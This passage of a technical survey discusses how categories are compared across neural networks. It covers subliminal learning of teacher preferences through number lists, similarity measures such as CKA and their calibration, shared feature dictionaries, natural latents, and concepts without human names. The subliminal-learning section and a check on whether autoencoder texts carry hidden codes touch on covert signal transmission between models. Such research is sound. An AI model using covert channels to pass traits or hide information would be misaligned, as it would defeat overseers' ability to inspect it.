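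*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap between model families. It trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

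Some of the signal is also less hidden than the first results suggested. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. Between copies of the same model, these lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer for Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent for OLMo. Unrelated models could plausibly respond similarly to some number frequencies, for example because both learned from human text in which certain numbers and animals occur together.

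Tang and colleagues found more transfer between unrelated models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. In this setup, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, those probabilities include the probability of "bear" itself. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names left almost no transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one, while some remained between copies of the same model. The large effects between unrelated models therefore seem to depend mostly on words openly related to the preference.

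Subliminal learning can also fail between models that share an ancestor. Nief and colleagues found that it generally disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training, and that it was weak when the LoRA rank was too low or too high. It also disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues observed it in a small Pythia model trained this way. Failure to pass on a preference is therefore only weak evidence that two models are unrelated, and success is also weak evidence that they share an ancestor.

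### Drift within a lineage

Even when teacher and student are copies of the same model, the student may not acquire the same trait the teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city and measured how the student's probabilities changed for all 30 options in the same list. A teacher that favoured "emerald" could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 of those, such an option belonged to the same group as the favourite, for example the same family of colours. Teacher and student have nearly the same internal coordinates here, so shared coordinates do not ensure that a specific category passes on intact.

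An ancestor and its descendant can also respond differently to the same signal. Tang and colleagues trained students on teachers' word probabilities, using versions of Pythia saved at different points in the same training run. Teachers from step 2,000 passed their preference to students from step 8,000 or later. The later teachers had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000, which had not yet developed whatever a student needs to acquire the preference.

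Small changes can add up over several generations. Suppose engineers fine-tune a truck classifier 20 times, each time on a new customer's photographs, and each round changes its answers on 2 percent of a fixed test set. If no answer changes twice, the last version disagrees with the first on 40 percent of the test set. By the criterion of common descent, all 21 versions still have the same category, just as an arm and a wing are the same part. An engineer who relies on the original validation could therefore be badly wrong about which vehicles the category now includes, despite being right about where it came from.

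## Comparing categories between independently trained networks

Two networks that started from different random weights don't share coordinates the way a network and its fine-tuned copy do, so a direction copied from one to the other is usually meaningless. Researchers instead compare how each network relates the same inputs to one another, or learn a translation between their coordinates.

### Reordered neurons

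Take a layer that computes ReLU(Wx) from an input x, followed by output weights V. Let P be a matrix that puts the neurons in a different order. A second network with the weights PW and VPᵀ has the output

VPᵀ ReLU(PWx) = VPᵀP ReLU(Wx) = V ReLU(Wx)

The first step works because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and the second because Pᵀ undoes the reordering, so the two networks give the same output for every input. But if the layer has two neurons and the first network represents "truck" along (1, 0), the second represents it along (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between these directions is 0. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! orderings, a number with 2,568 digits.

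However, reordering doesn't change the distance between two activations. If the activations for two truck photographs are close together in the first network, they are equally close in the second.

### Two measures of similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products. Let each row of X be the first network's activation for one input, minus that network's average activation, and define Y in the same way for the second network. In its linear form,

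CKA = |XᵀY|² / (|XᵀX| · |YᵀY|)

where |·| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Put differently, each network fills in a table with the dot product of every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 if the networks differ only by a reordering, a rotation or a uniform rescaling.

For example, suppose two networks are given four photographs: a truck by day, a truck at night, a cat by day and a cat at night. The first network has a single neuron, with the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, which separates trucks from cats. The second has the same neuron and another with the values 1, −1, 1 and −1, which separates day from night. Then |XᵀY|² = 16, |XᵀX| = 4 and |YᵀY| = √32 = 5.66, so CKA is 16/22.6 = 0.71. One can't tell from this score that the networks separate trucks from cats identically and differ only on the time of day.

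Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the order of the distances. For each input i, one lists its k nearest neighbours in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the share that appears in both lists:

overlap = average of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If four of a truck photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, that photograph contributes 0.4.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

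In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever their architecture, training data or type of input. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argue that this happens because all the data comes from the same reality, which any sufficiently capable network learns to approximate. If they are right, two unrelated networks could have the same "truck" category because both learned it from the same world.

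The main evidence came from captioned photographs. Researchers gave the photographs to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured how far the two kinds of model agreed on which items were neighbours. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated this with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. It argues that two sources of chance similarity inflated the earlier scores.

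### Chance similarity and calibration

One source is the width of the layers. Suppose two networks produce independent random noise, with d = 4,096 neurons each and n = 1,001 samples. They have nothing in common, so a good measure should be close to zero. If one divides every matrix product in the CKA formula by n − 1, which cancels out, the numerator has an expected value of

d²/(n − 1) = 4,096²/1,000 ≈ 16,777

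The denominator is about d + d²/(n − 1) ≈ 20,873, so CKA is about 0.80. In general, CKA is roughly d/(d + n − 1), so wider networks look more alike. With 100,001 samples, the same noise would give a CKA of about 0.04.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. Each of an input's ten neighbours in one network has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among the input's ten neighbours in the other. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1) = 0.01, however wide the networks are.

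Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 32 layers each provide 1,024 pairs. If each unrelated pair had a 1 percent chance of exceeding some score, and the pairs were independent, at least one would almost certainly exceed it. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but deeper networks are still more likely to get a high score by chance.

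Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that each photograph meets a random caption. They use the same shuffle for all layers, recompute the highest score, and repeat this many times. The threshold τ is normally the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores together with the real one. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

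where s is the original score. With τ = 0.80, an original score of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of activations fits the other after a rotation, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues found no agreement on the distances between nearby points. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks come to agree about which inputs are neighbours, but not about the overall geometry. A correlation of 0.45 is still considerable, so their claim that the global trend has largely disappeared is somewhat strong.

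### What the networks agree on

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration can remove a real trend. Suppose a middle layer pair scores 0.50 against a chance level of 0.10, while another pair scores 0.45 by chance. Calibrating the middle pair alone gives 0.44. Calibrating the maximum over both pairs compares 0.50 with about 0.45 and gives only 0.09. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end of the networks, the trend stayed positive. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges.

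*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper instead uses a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The share of links that two networks had in common rose with capability even after calibration. The trend flattened when the lengths of the shared links also had to match.

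The tree is less global than it sounds, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 percent of those the networks shared. The finding about distances is more convincing and could have a simple explanation. If one network places three photographs at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a photograph of a truck and another places them at 1, 4 and 9, the order of the truck's neighbours is the same in both networks, but their relative distances differ.

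Agreement also depends on the scale of the comparison. Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap between vision and language models drops when the number of neighbours stays fixed and the test set grows. In a small set, a truck's ten nearest neighbours might include vans and buses, but in a very large one they might all be similar red pickups, which most captions don't distinguish. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the test set, so at least part of the drop comes from comparing a smaller share of the set. Both results suggest that a vision model and a language model can agree on roughly what counts as a truck while ordering the individual trucks differently.

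### Untrained networks

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that trained language models resembled each other less than untrained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if training made networks converge. Across 14 models given 800 reasoning problems, average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture and that training drives the models apart.

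The CKA figures support this only weakly, because Usama and Chang did not calibrate them by shuffling. Independent noise as wide as one of their models, Llama-3.2-3B (3,072 dimensions), would score about 0.79 on 800 samples. But chance cannot explain their neighbour overlap, which was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, against a baseline below 0.01. An untrained network still maps similar texts to similar activations, so the neighbours in two untrained networks can overlap even though neither has learned any categories.

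*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports a smaller comparison, between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 on a short list of word pairs. CKA was at least 0.81 before training and at most 0.015 after it, while neighbour overlap rose from 0.05–0.06 to 0.18–0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA to a few neurons with very large activations, which can dominate the measure in trained models. With so few words, the high CKA of the untrained models could also be due to chance. Both measures need an untrained control, because CKA was higher for untrained networks in both studies and neighbour overlap was higher for them in one.

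Even where trained networks have similar representations, the similarity may lie mainly in how they represent the input. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models were also more similar on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), but the reverse was true for mathematics.

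### Dimensions that recur across vision models

Scores for a whole layer cannot show whether "truck" in particular is shared. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke the comparison down into parts. They gave 162 vision models the same 22,248 photographs, which covered 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations of the second-to-last layer. For each model they built a table S of similarities between photographs and looked for a table W, with no negative entries, such that

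S ≈ WWᵀ

Each of W's 50 columns is one dimension and lists how strongly that dimension applies to each photograph. One dimension might be strong for all animals, another for anything red. Because the strengths refer to photographs and not neurons, the order of the neurons doesn't matter.

Mahner and colleagues measured how universal each dimension is by pairing the dimensions of every two models one to one. They took the squared cosine similarity of each pair, corrected it for chance by shuffling, and averaged over the other 161 models. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match with every other model. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated runs on a single model reached a median of 0.84. Even the most universal dimensions therefore fall further short of a perfect match than the method's own instability can explain. Untrained networks scored near zero, which makes this measure more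 informative about learned categories than raw CKA.

People can name most of the recurring dimensions. Human raters found no pattern in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. They described 80 percent of the most universal dimensions as showing a shared object or concept, sometimes together with a shared appearance. The more universal half of each model's dimensions was also better at predicting which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out. Its predictions matched people's choices 42 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing.

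The dimensions that don't recur also matter, since removing one damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. Universality did not reliably correlate with a model's size or its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that more capable models converge.

Besides learning from the same world, most of the models learned from photographs that people had taken or selected, and many learned from human labels. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, although all the networks scored low on universality. Shared tasks could therefore explain part of the agreement.

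*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) examined two code models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, on 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust. For each construct, such as a loop, Wilam found the neurons that were active in every prompt containing it, then removed those that were also active when the keyword appeared outside its normal role, for example in a comment. The share of neurons left over measures how much of the response is specific to the construct. The constructs ranked similarly by this share in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, so an engineer who found a category in one model would have to search for its layer again in the other. The similar rankings don't show that the two models' "loop" categories cover the same cases, because Wilam attributes the share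 partly to each keyword's ambiguity, which is the same for both models.

### One dictionary for several models

Matching features between separately trained sparse autoencoders works poorly, since even two autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different features. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) instead trained one dictionary of features for four language models of about a billion weights each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number, such as 500, is meant to refer to the same feature in all four.

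The models read the same passages, and training aligns the points where their word pieces end. Half the time, training scales each model's feature strengths to the same overall size, adds them up across models, and activates the features with the highest totals. The rest of the time, it uses one randomly chosen model to select the active features for all four, so that the dictionary also works with a single model. Each model's strengths must then reconstruct its own activations and those of the other three.

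When only one model was used to select the features, the shared dictionary explained 80.3 percent of the variance in activations on average, compared with 83.1 percent for separate dictionaries. Rebuilding one model's activations from another's feature strengths explained 74.9 percent. About a quarter of the variance was not recovered, although even a dictionary trained for one model missed 17 percent. Feature strengths were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models with the shared dictionary as with separate dictionaries matched after training.

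Training explicitly rewards this agreement, so the result shows that a common dictionary is possible, not that each model would arrive at it. A flexible enough encoder could also compute a feature that its model doesn't separate out. The encoders are linear apart from the ReLU, which limits this risk. Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

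### One adapter pair per model

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) connects models through a common space without requiring sparse features. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and another out of it, and the remaining components are small networks that all the models share. Activations for the same text should be close together in the space. Adding a new model later requires training only its two adapters, much as the affine map connected an image classifier to CLIP.

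They trained the space on four models and then added a fifth, OLMo-2-7B. A probe trained on the four models worked on OLMo without adjustment. Its average score across nine categories, such as refusals and toxic text, was 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original four, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. OLMo's lowest score was 0.853, for social bias.

Models were also compared using a sparse autoencoder trained on the common space. When two models processed the same text, their sets of 32 active features had an average intersection over union of about 0.6, so about 24 of the 32 features matched. Random sets would have an intersection over union of about 0.001.

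Kim and colleagues tested whether one model can use a state translated from another. They inserted the first model's translated activation into the middle of the second model and let the second model's upper layers finish the prediction. The resulting next word or word piece matched the second model's normal prediction 72 to 88 percent of the time, which was 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points more often than the two models normally agreed. The upper layers were therefore using the translated state and not just repeating the first model's answer.

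These results apply only to models that passed a compatibility test. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and checked how often the mapped activation was closest to Llama's activation for the same text, out of 4,096 texts. The models they kept scored at least 90 percent, and the ones they rejected scored 5 percent or less. Some independently trained models therefore seem to be related by a nearly linear map at the chosen layer. The rejected models do not seem to be, though a nonlinear map might still connect them.

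### Moving activations between architectures

Cárdenas Piepereit ran a harder test in which the receiving model had to write text. A small network learned to translate activations between models from different companies. On 20 new questions, the translated activation was closest to the correct one 45 to 50 percent of the time for three pairs drawn from Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral. Chance is 5 percent. Translation from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions, succeeded only 5 percent of the time, the same as chance.

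The next experiment inserted a translated question into a model whose prompt was just "Answer:". A trial counted as a success if the generated text was closer to that question than to the other 19. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, 7 of 30 trials succeeded, compared with none of the control trials, which inserted a different question. With so few trials, this result is only just significant (p = 0.047). Each of the two transfers into Mistral failed in all 30 trials, although translation into Mistral had worked well on the earlier test, so good alignment doesn't guarantee that an inserted state will have the intended effect.

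Phi-3's output also matched the original question only loosely. After receiving the question of how many wheels a bicycle has, it wrote about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the experiment transferred a vehicle, meaning the pattern that carries a representation, but did not show that its content survived. Perhaps the networks shared only a broader category, such as "counting parts".

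### Natural latents

These experiments show that some categories can be translated, but not which ones should be translatable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer a theory of this in *Natural Latents*. They consider two systems that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables, or latents, and ask when one system's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the other's.

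Take two observations, X1 and X2, such as the left and right halves of a photograph. A latent L is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once L is known, X1 gives no further information about X2.
- **Redundancy:** either X1 or X2 alone is enough to determine L.

A machine secretly picks one of two coins, one that lands heads 20 percent of the time and one that lands heads 80 percent of the time, and tosses it 200 times. The first 100 tosses are almost certainly enough to identify the coin, and so are the last 100. Given the coin, the two sets of tosses are independent. The coin's identity is therefore a natural latent, up to a tiny error.

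Such latents can be translated because each determines the other. Suppose the second system has a latent M that mediates between X1 and X2, and the first has a latent L that is redundant. Redundancy means that L = f(X1) = g(X2) for some functions f and g. Given M, X1 and X2 are independent, so f(X1) and g(X2) are too. Since f(X1) and g(X2) are also always equal, they must be constant given M. L therefore has a single value for each value of M, so M determines L. If both latents are natural, the same argument shows that L also determines M. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that these conditions are necessary for a guarantee of this kind.

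"Truck" would normally meet only the second condition. Each half of a photograph may show that the vehicle is a truck, but the halves also share its colour and the lighting, so knowing that it is a truck doesn't make them independent. Redundancy is still enough for translation in one direction, because any system with a latent that captures everything the two halves have in common would have enough information to determine "truck".

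Trained networks only partly fit the theory. The proof assumes that the two systems agree on the probabilities of the observations, but a truck classifier doesn't predict photographs and may discard whatever its task doesn't need. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that it is simple enough to learn. A complicated enough map could also do the categorising itself, as happened with unrestricted alignment maps. The models that Kim and colleagues rejected therefore don't refute the theorem.

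Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity, or systems that must cope with missing inputs, to tend towards natural latents. The vision results agree in part. Object categories often meet the redundancy condition, and they dominated the dimensions that recurred. But the viewpoint is usually readable from either half of a photograph too, and the dimensions specific to one model varied more with features such as viewpoint, texture and colour than with the kind of object. One explanation is that training to recognise objects makes networks discard the viewpoint to different degrees. None of these experiments measured mediation or redundancy. One could measure redundancy by covering half of each photograph and checking whether the category is still readable from the rest. One could then test whether the most redundant categories are the ones that other networks share.

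### From structure to content

Landau and Keren object that even a perfect match in structure would not show what the matching states represent. Measures such as CKA depend only on how activations vary with the inputs, so they are subject to the disjunction problem. Two networks could agree on every photograph in a test because both have the category "truck", or because both have "truck or bus in poor light" and the test includes no badly lit buses. On this view, the evidence for convergence shows only that networks develop similar useful structures, not that they are recovering the structure of reality.

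They see the corrections by Gröger and colleagues as a practical instance of this problem, since larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental matches. But the two problems are different. Shuffling the pairs measures how much similarity would arise by chance, while the link between trucks and roads is a real regularity in photographs, so every network that relies on it would pass the calibrated test.

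The best reply is that researchers can compare how two networks use a state as well as how they structure it. Landau and Keren themselves prefer function as a guide to content. Researchers could translate one classifier's "truck" state into another classifier and check whether the second then answers "truck", keeps its answers about other properties, and makes the mistakes the first would make. The experiment in which one language model finished another's prediction is an early version of this test, although it used whole activations rather than single categories.

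This reply greatly reduces the number of contents that fit, but it cannot separate contents that the networks' training never separated, as with the dog and the badly lit horse. An engineer who needs to rule out "truck or bus in poor light" still has to show both networks some badly lit buses.

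## Categories for which humans have no word

Two networks could also share a category that no person has. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. An unfamiliar combination of familiar concepts doesn't count. For example, anyone who understands "human" and "fish" can understand "mermaid" without ever having seen one.

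The examples are all hypothetical. In one, the same feature responds when a speaker makes a false promise, when a piece of music moves to a different chord from the one listeners expect (a deceptive cadence), when an exception changes what a law means, and when a late step in a program changes its result. "Overturned expectation" roughly fits all four, but the model might group them by a more precise property that people have never needed to think about.

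### Designation and interpretation

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designating a state from interpreting it, though researchers usually do both together. Designating a state means specifying which one is under study, for example by giving its coordinates or the procedure that finds it, while interpreting it means explaining in human concepts what it represents. Biologists can designate many patterns in sperm whale calls by their rhythm and tempo, but they don't know what most of the calls are for. Similarly, an engineer could know where a feature is, what activates it and how removing it changes the output without knowing what it represents.

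The distinction is useful because most methods for testing features don't require a feature to have a name. But the claim depends on what counts as an "adequate" concept, and Pierucci and colleagues set no threshold. A reasonable threshold is that a person who knows the concept can sort new inputs in roughly the same way the feature does.

Researchers may keep finding familiar concepts because most methods search for concepts that people already have, and even unsupervised dictionaries are judged by whether their features have readable names. The lack of known xeno-representations is therefore weak evidence against them, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

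### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to support the possibility of categories for which humans have no word. They treat a property as any set of internal states. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so one can put them in a numbered list. If a layer has infinitely many possible states, Cantor's theorem implies that no such list can include all its properties, so some properties have no description.

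Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. Every property therefore has a description in principle, though it may be far too long to use. Suppose a layer has ten neurons that are each either on or off. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, properties. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are only about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so almost no property has a description that short.

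However, the network can't use most of these properties either. A later neuron that switches on when a weighted sum of the ten values passes a threshold can pick out at most 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰, which is few enough to give each its own 21-character code. Deeper networks can pick out more, but the network's weights and the rules for running it are a finite description of any property it computes. This description identifies the property without interpreting it. The counting argument therefore doesn't show that trained networks use indescribable properties, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that whether they do is an empirical question.

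### A search that starts from the model

One proposal is to reverse the usual order of work. Researchers would first look for a structure that recurs across prompts and datasets, then intervene on it, and then try to name it. A candidate should meet three conditions: researchers can find it reliably, changing it has a reproducible effect, and attempts to name it give weak or unstable results even though the structure is stable.

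The effect can be anything measurable, even an increase in how often the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter "a". To rule out general disruption, the experimenter compares the effect with those of equally large changes along random directions, on the same prompts. The final test should use new data, because if a researcher checks 1,000 features against 100 possible effects at the 5 percent level, about 5,000 combinations will look significant by chance.

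The third condition is the weakest. Unstable names could indicate a category that people lack, but a feature that responds to several unrelated things, such as Socrates and Los Angeles, would probably have unstable names too.

Pierucci and colleagues think that training models to cooperate could make xeno-representations more common. They cite experiments in which agents that started out communicating in a human language drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at a task. But a code that humans can't read can still express ordinary concepts, so this drift is only indirect evidence for their claim.

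### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's categories comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, so it could have developed concepts that human players had missed. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) looks for these concepts as vectors in the network's activations. The method compares the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a worse line that it considered. It then uses convex optimization to find a vector with few non-zero entries whose dot product with the activations is higher for the preferred line than for the worse one.

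The researchers kept a concept only if another network could learn it from example positions and if it seemed to be missing from human games. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better when they tried new positions.

The players may have learned the particular concepts, or they may just have learned to consider the kind of unusual move that AlphaZero likes. A comparison group that practised on positions from different concepts would help separate these explanations. The researchers also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, which probably removed many of those that people would have found hardest. The study shows that people can learn some machine concepts, but not that they can learn all of them.

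A non-human concept can become a human one. Under Freiesleben's definition, this happens when a grandmaster learns one of AlphaZero's concepts and explains it to another player, even if the concept has no name.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations. But the fall in accuracy doesn't show that other concepts have replaced the human ones. The deeper layers may store the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, or discard them once the network has used them.

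### Natural language autoencoders

Language models allow a more direct test, which is to put an activation into words and see how much survives. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built an autoencoder that uses English text where a sparse autoencoder uses feature strengths. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a text t of under 500 tokens (words and word pieces). Another copy, the reconstructor, reads the text and produces an estimate R(t) of the activation. Training minimises the average of |h − R(t)|², and the score is the fraction of variance explained:

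FVE = 1 − (average of |h − R(t)|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives 0.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so the texts probably contain little information in hidden code.

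### What reconstruction shows about meaning

The score measures the fraction of variance reconstructed, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80 percent of a model's categories can be put into words. A text could completely miss an unnamed category that accounts for 5 percent of the variance and still score 0.95. The reconstructor could also restore a category that the text never describes. It is made from the model's own early layers, so the phrase "a deceptive cadence in a Bach chorale" may activate the same unnamed feature that the original music text activated.

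An autoencoder can also get much of its score by quoting the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its texts repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the input, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor trained on the last 12 tokens, without any description, scored 0.64, while the full autoencoder scored about 0.8. The paper doesn't treat this as a major problem so far, because the texts still did well on its other evaluations.

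Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that a text only has to identify an activation, which it can do without describing it correctly. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but if a model is working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, only the first phrase indicates why Texas is relevant. A false statement about the activation's role would also score well if its wording led the reconstructor to the same activation.

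The evidence partly supports them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the input from the texts, and removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims on a related topic hurt more than removing false claims on unrelated topics, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. The score thus seems to reward claims for being close to the right topic, as true claims usually are.

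Interventions are a better test of a text's accuracy. In one experiment, Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the text describing its activations at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model along the difference. Claude then switched to a mouse rhyme about half the time. This shows that the edited words affect something the model uses. The method can't reveal a category that has no name, because the experimenter needs words to edit.

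### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* asks which parts of an activation dispose a model to say particular words, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the method computes the matrix

Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. It describes how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ affects the final layer on average. Multiplying Jℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The "J-space" contains the activations that one can build by adding a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with no negative strengths.

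The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in activations, but the paper's experiments suggest that humans can describe at least some of the other 90 percent. The researchers extracted vectors for many concepts with ordinary names by asking the model to talk about each one. Only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in a typical vector was in the J-space.

The J-space, though a small part of each vector, strongly affects what the model says. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the J-space parts of two items' vectors, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent when they swapped the remaining parts. The model therefore seems able to report what is in the J-space, but information outside it may still be quite ordinary. For example, the model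 correctly continued a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens, though the word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. Most of the dictionary features outside the J-space track syntax and similar routine information, much of which linguists can describe.

The lens covers only single tokens, so it can also miss concepts that people do have words for. For example, "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts and don't know whether they are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they fail to recognise. A xeno-representation could be among them, but the lens alone isn't enough to identify it.

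### Artefacts, mixtures and new categories

An unnamed feature could be an artefact of the method. Partly random dictionaries do nearly as well as trained ones on several standard tests, so a feature can look meaningful without being the network's own. An unnamed feature could also be a mixture of ordinary concepts that nobody has thought to combine. In a study of vision models by Mahner and colleagues, raters could make sense of nearly all the widely shared dimensions but few of those specific to one model, which favours these explanations.

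The usual checks on dictionaries and interventions can help rule out an artefact. A real feature should recur across random seeds and be absent from an untrained copy of the network, and changing it should have a more specific effect than random changes of the same size. But a mixture could pass all three checks.

To test whether an unnamed feature is just a mixture of named concepts, a researcher removes those concepts and checks whether anything useful remains. Suppose "surprise" lies along (1, 0, 0), "late in the passage" lies along (0, 1, 0), and the unnamed feature lies along (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). Removing its components along the first two directions leaves (0, 0, 0.6), which is 36 percent of the feature's squared length. The researcher then finds pairs of inputs that match on surprise and position but differ along this remainder, and swaps only the remainder between them. If the swap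 has no more effect than a random one, the two named concepts probably explain what the feature does. If it changes the output in the same specific way on new inputs, the two concepts don't fully explain the feature.

A mixture of named concepts used to explain an unnamed feature has to be limited to a few concepts. In a layer with three neurons, any three independent directions can be combined to produce the feature exactly, regardless of which concepts they represent. The Jacobian lens has more word directions than the layer has dimensions, so without a limit, a mixture of words could appear to explain almost any direction. The researcher should choose the concepts on one set of inputs, test them on another, and check how well concepts found by the same search explain random directions.

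A useful remainder could still be an ordinary concept missing from the list. The next step would be to try teaching it, as in the AlphaZero study, by giving people and a second network the same labelled examples and testing both on new ones. If the people learn to sort the new examples, humans can learn the category. If only the network learns, the case for a xeno-representation is much stronger, though the people may have failed only because of limited memory. For example, hardly anyone could see at a glance whether an input has an odd number of 30 properties, but anyone can understand the rule and check it with a pencil. Participants should therefore have paper, software and plenty of time.
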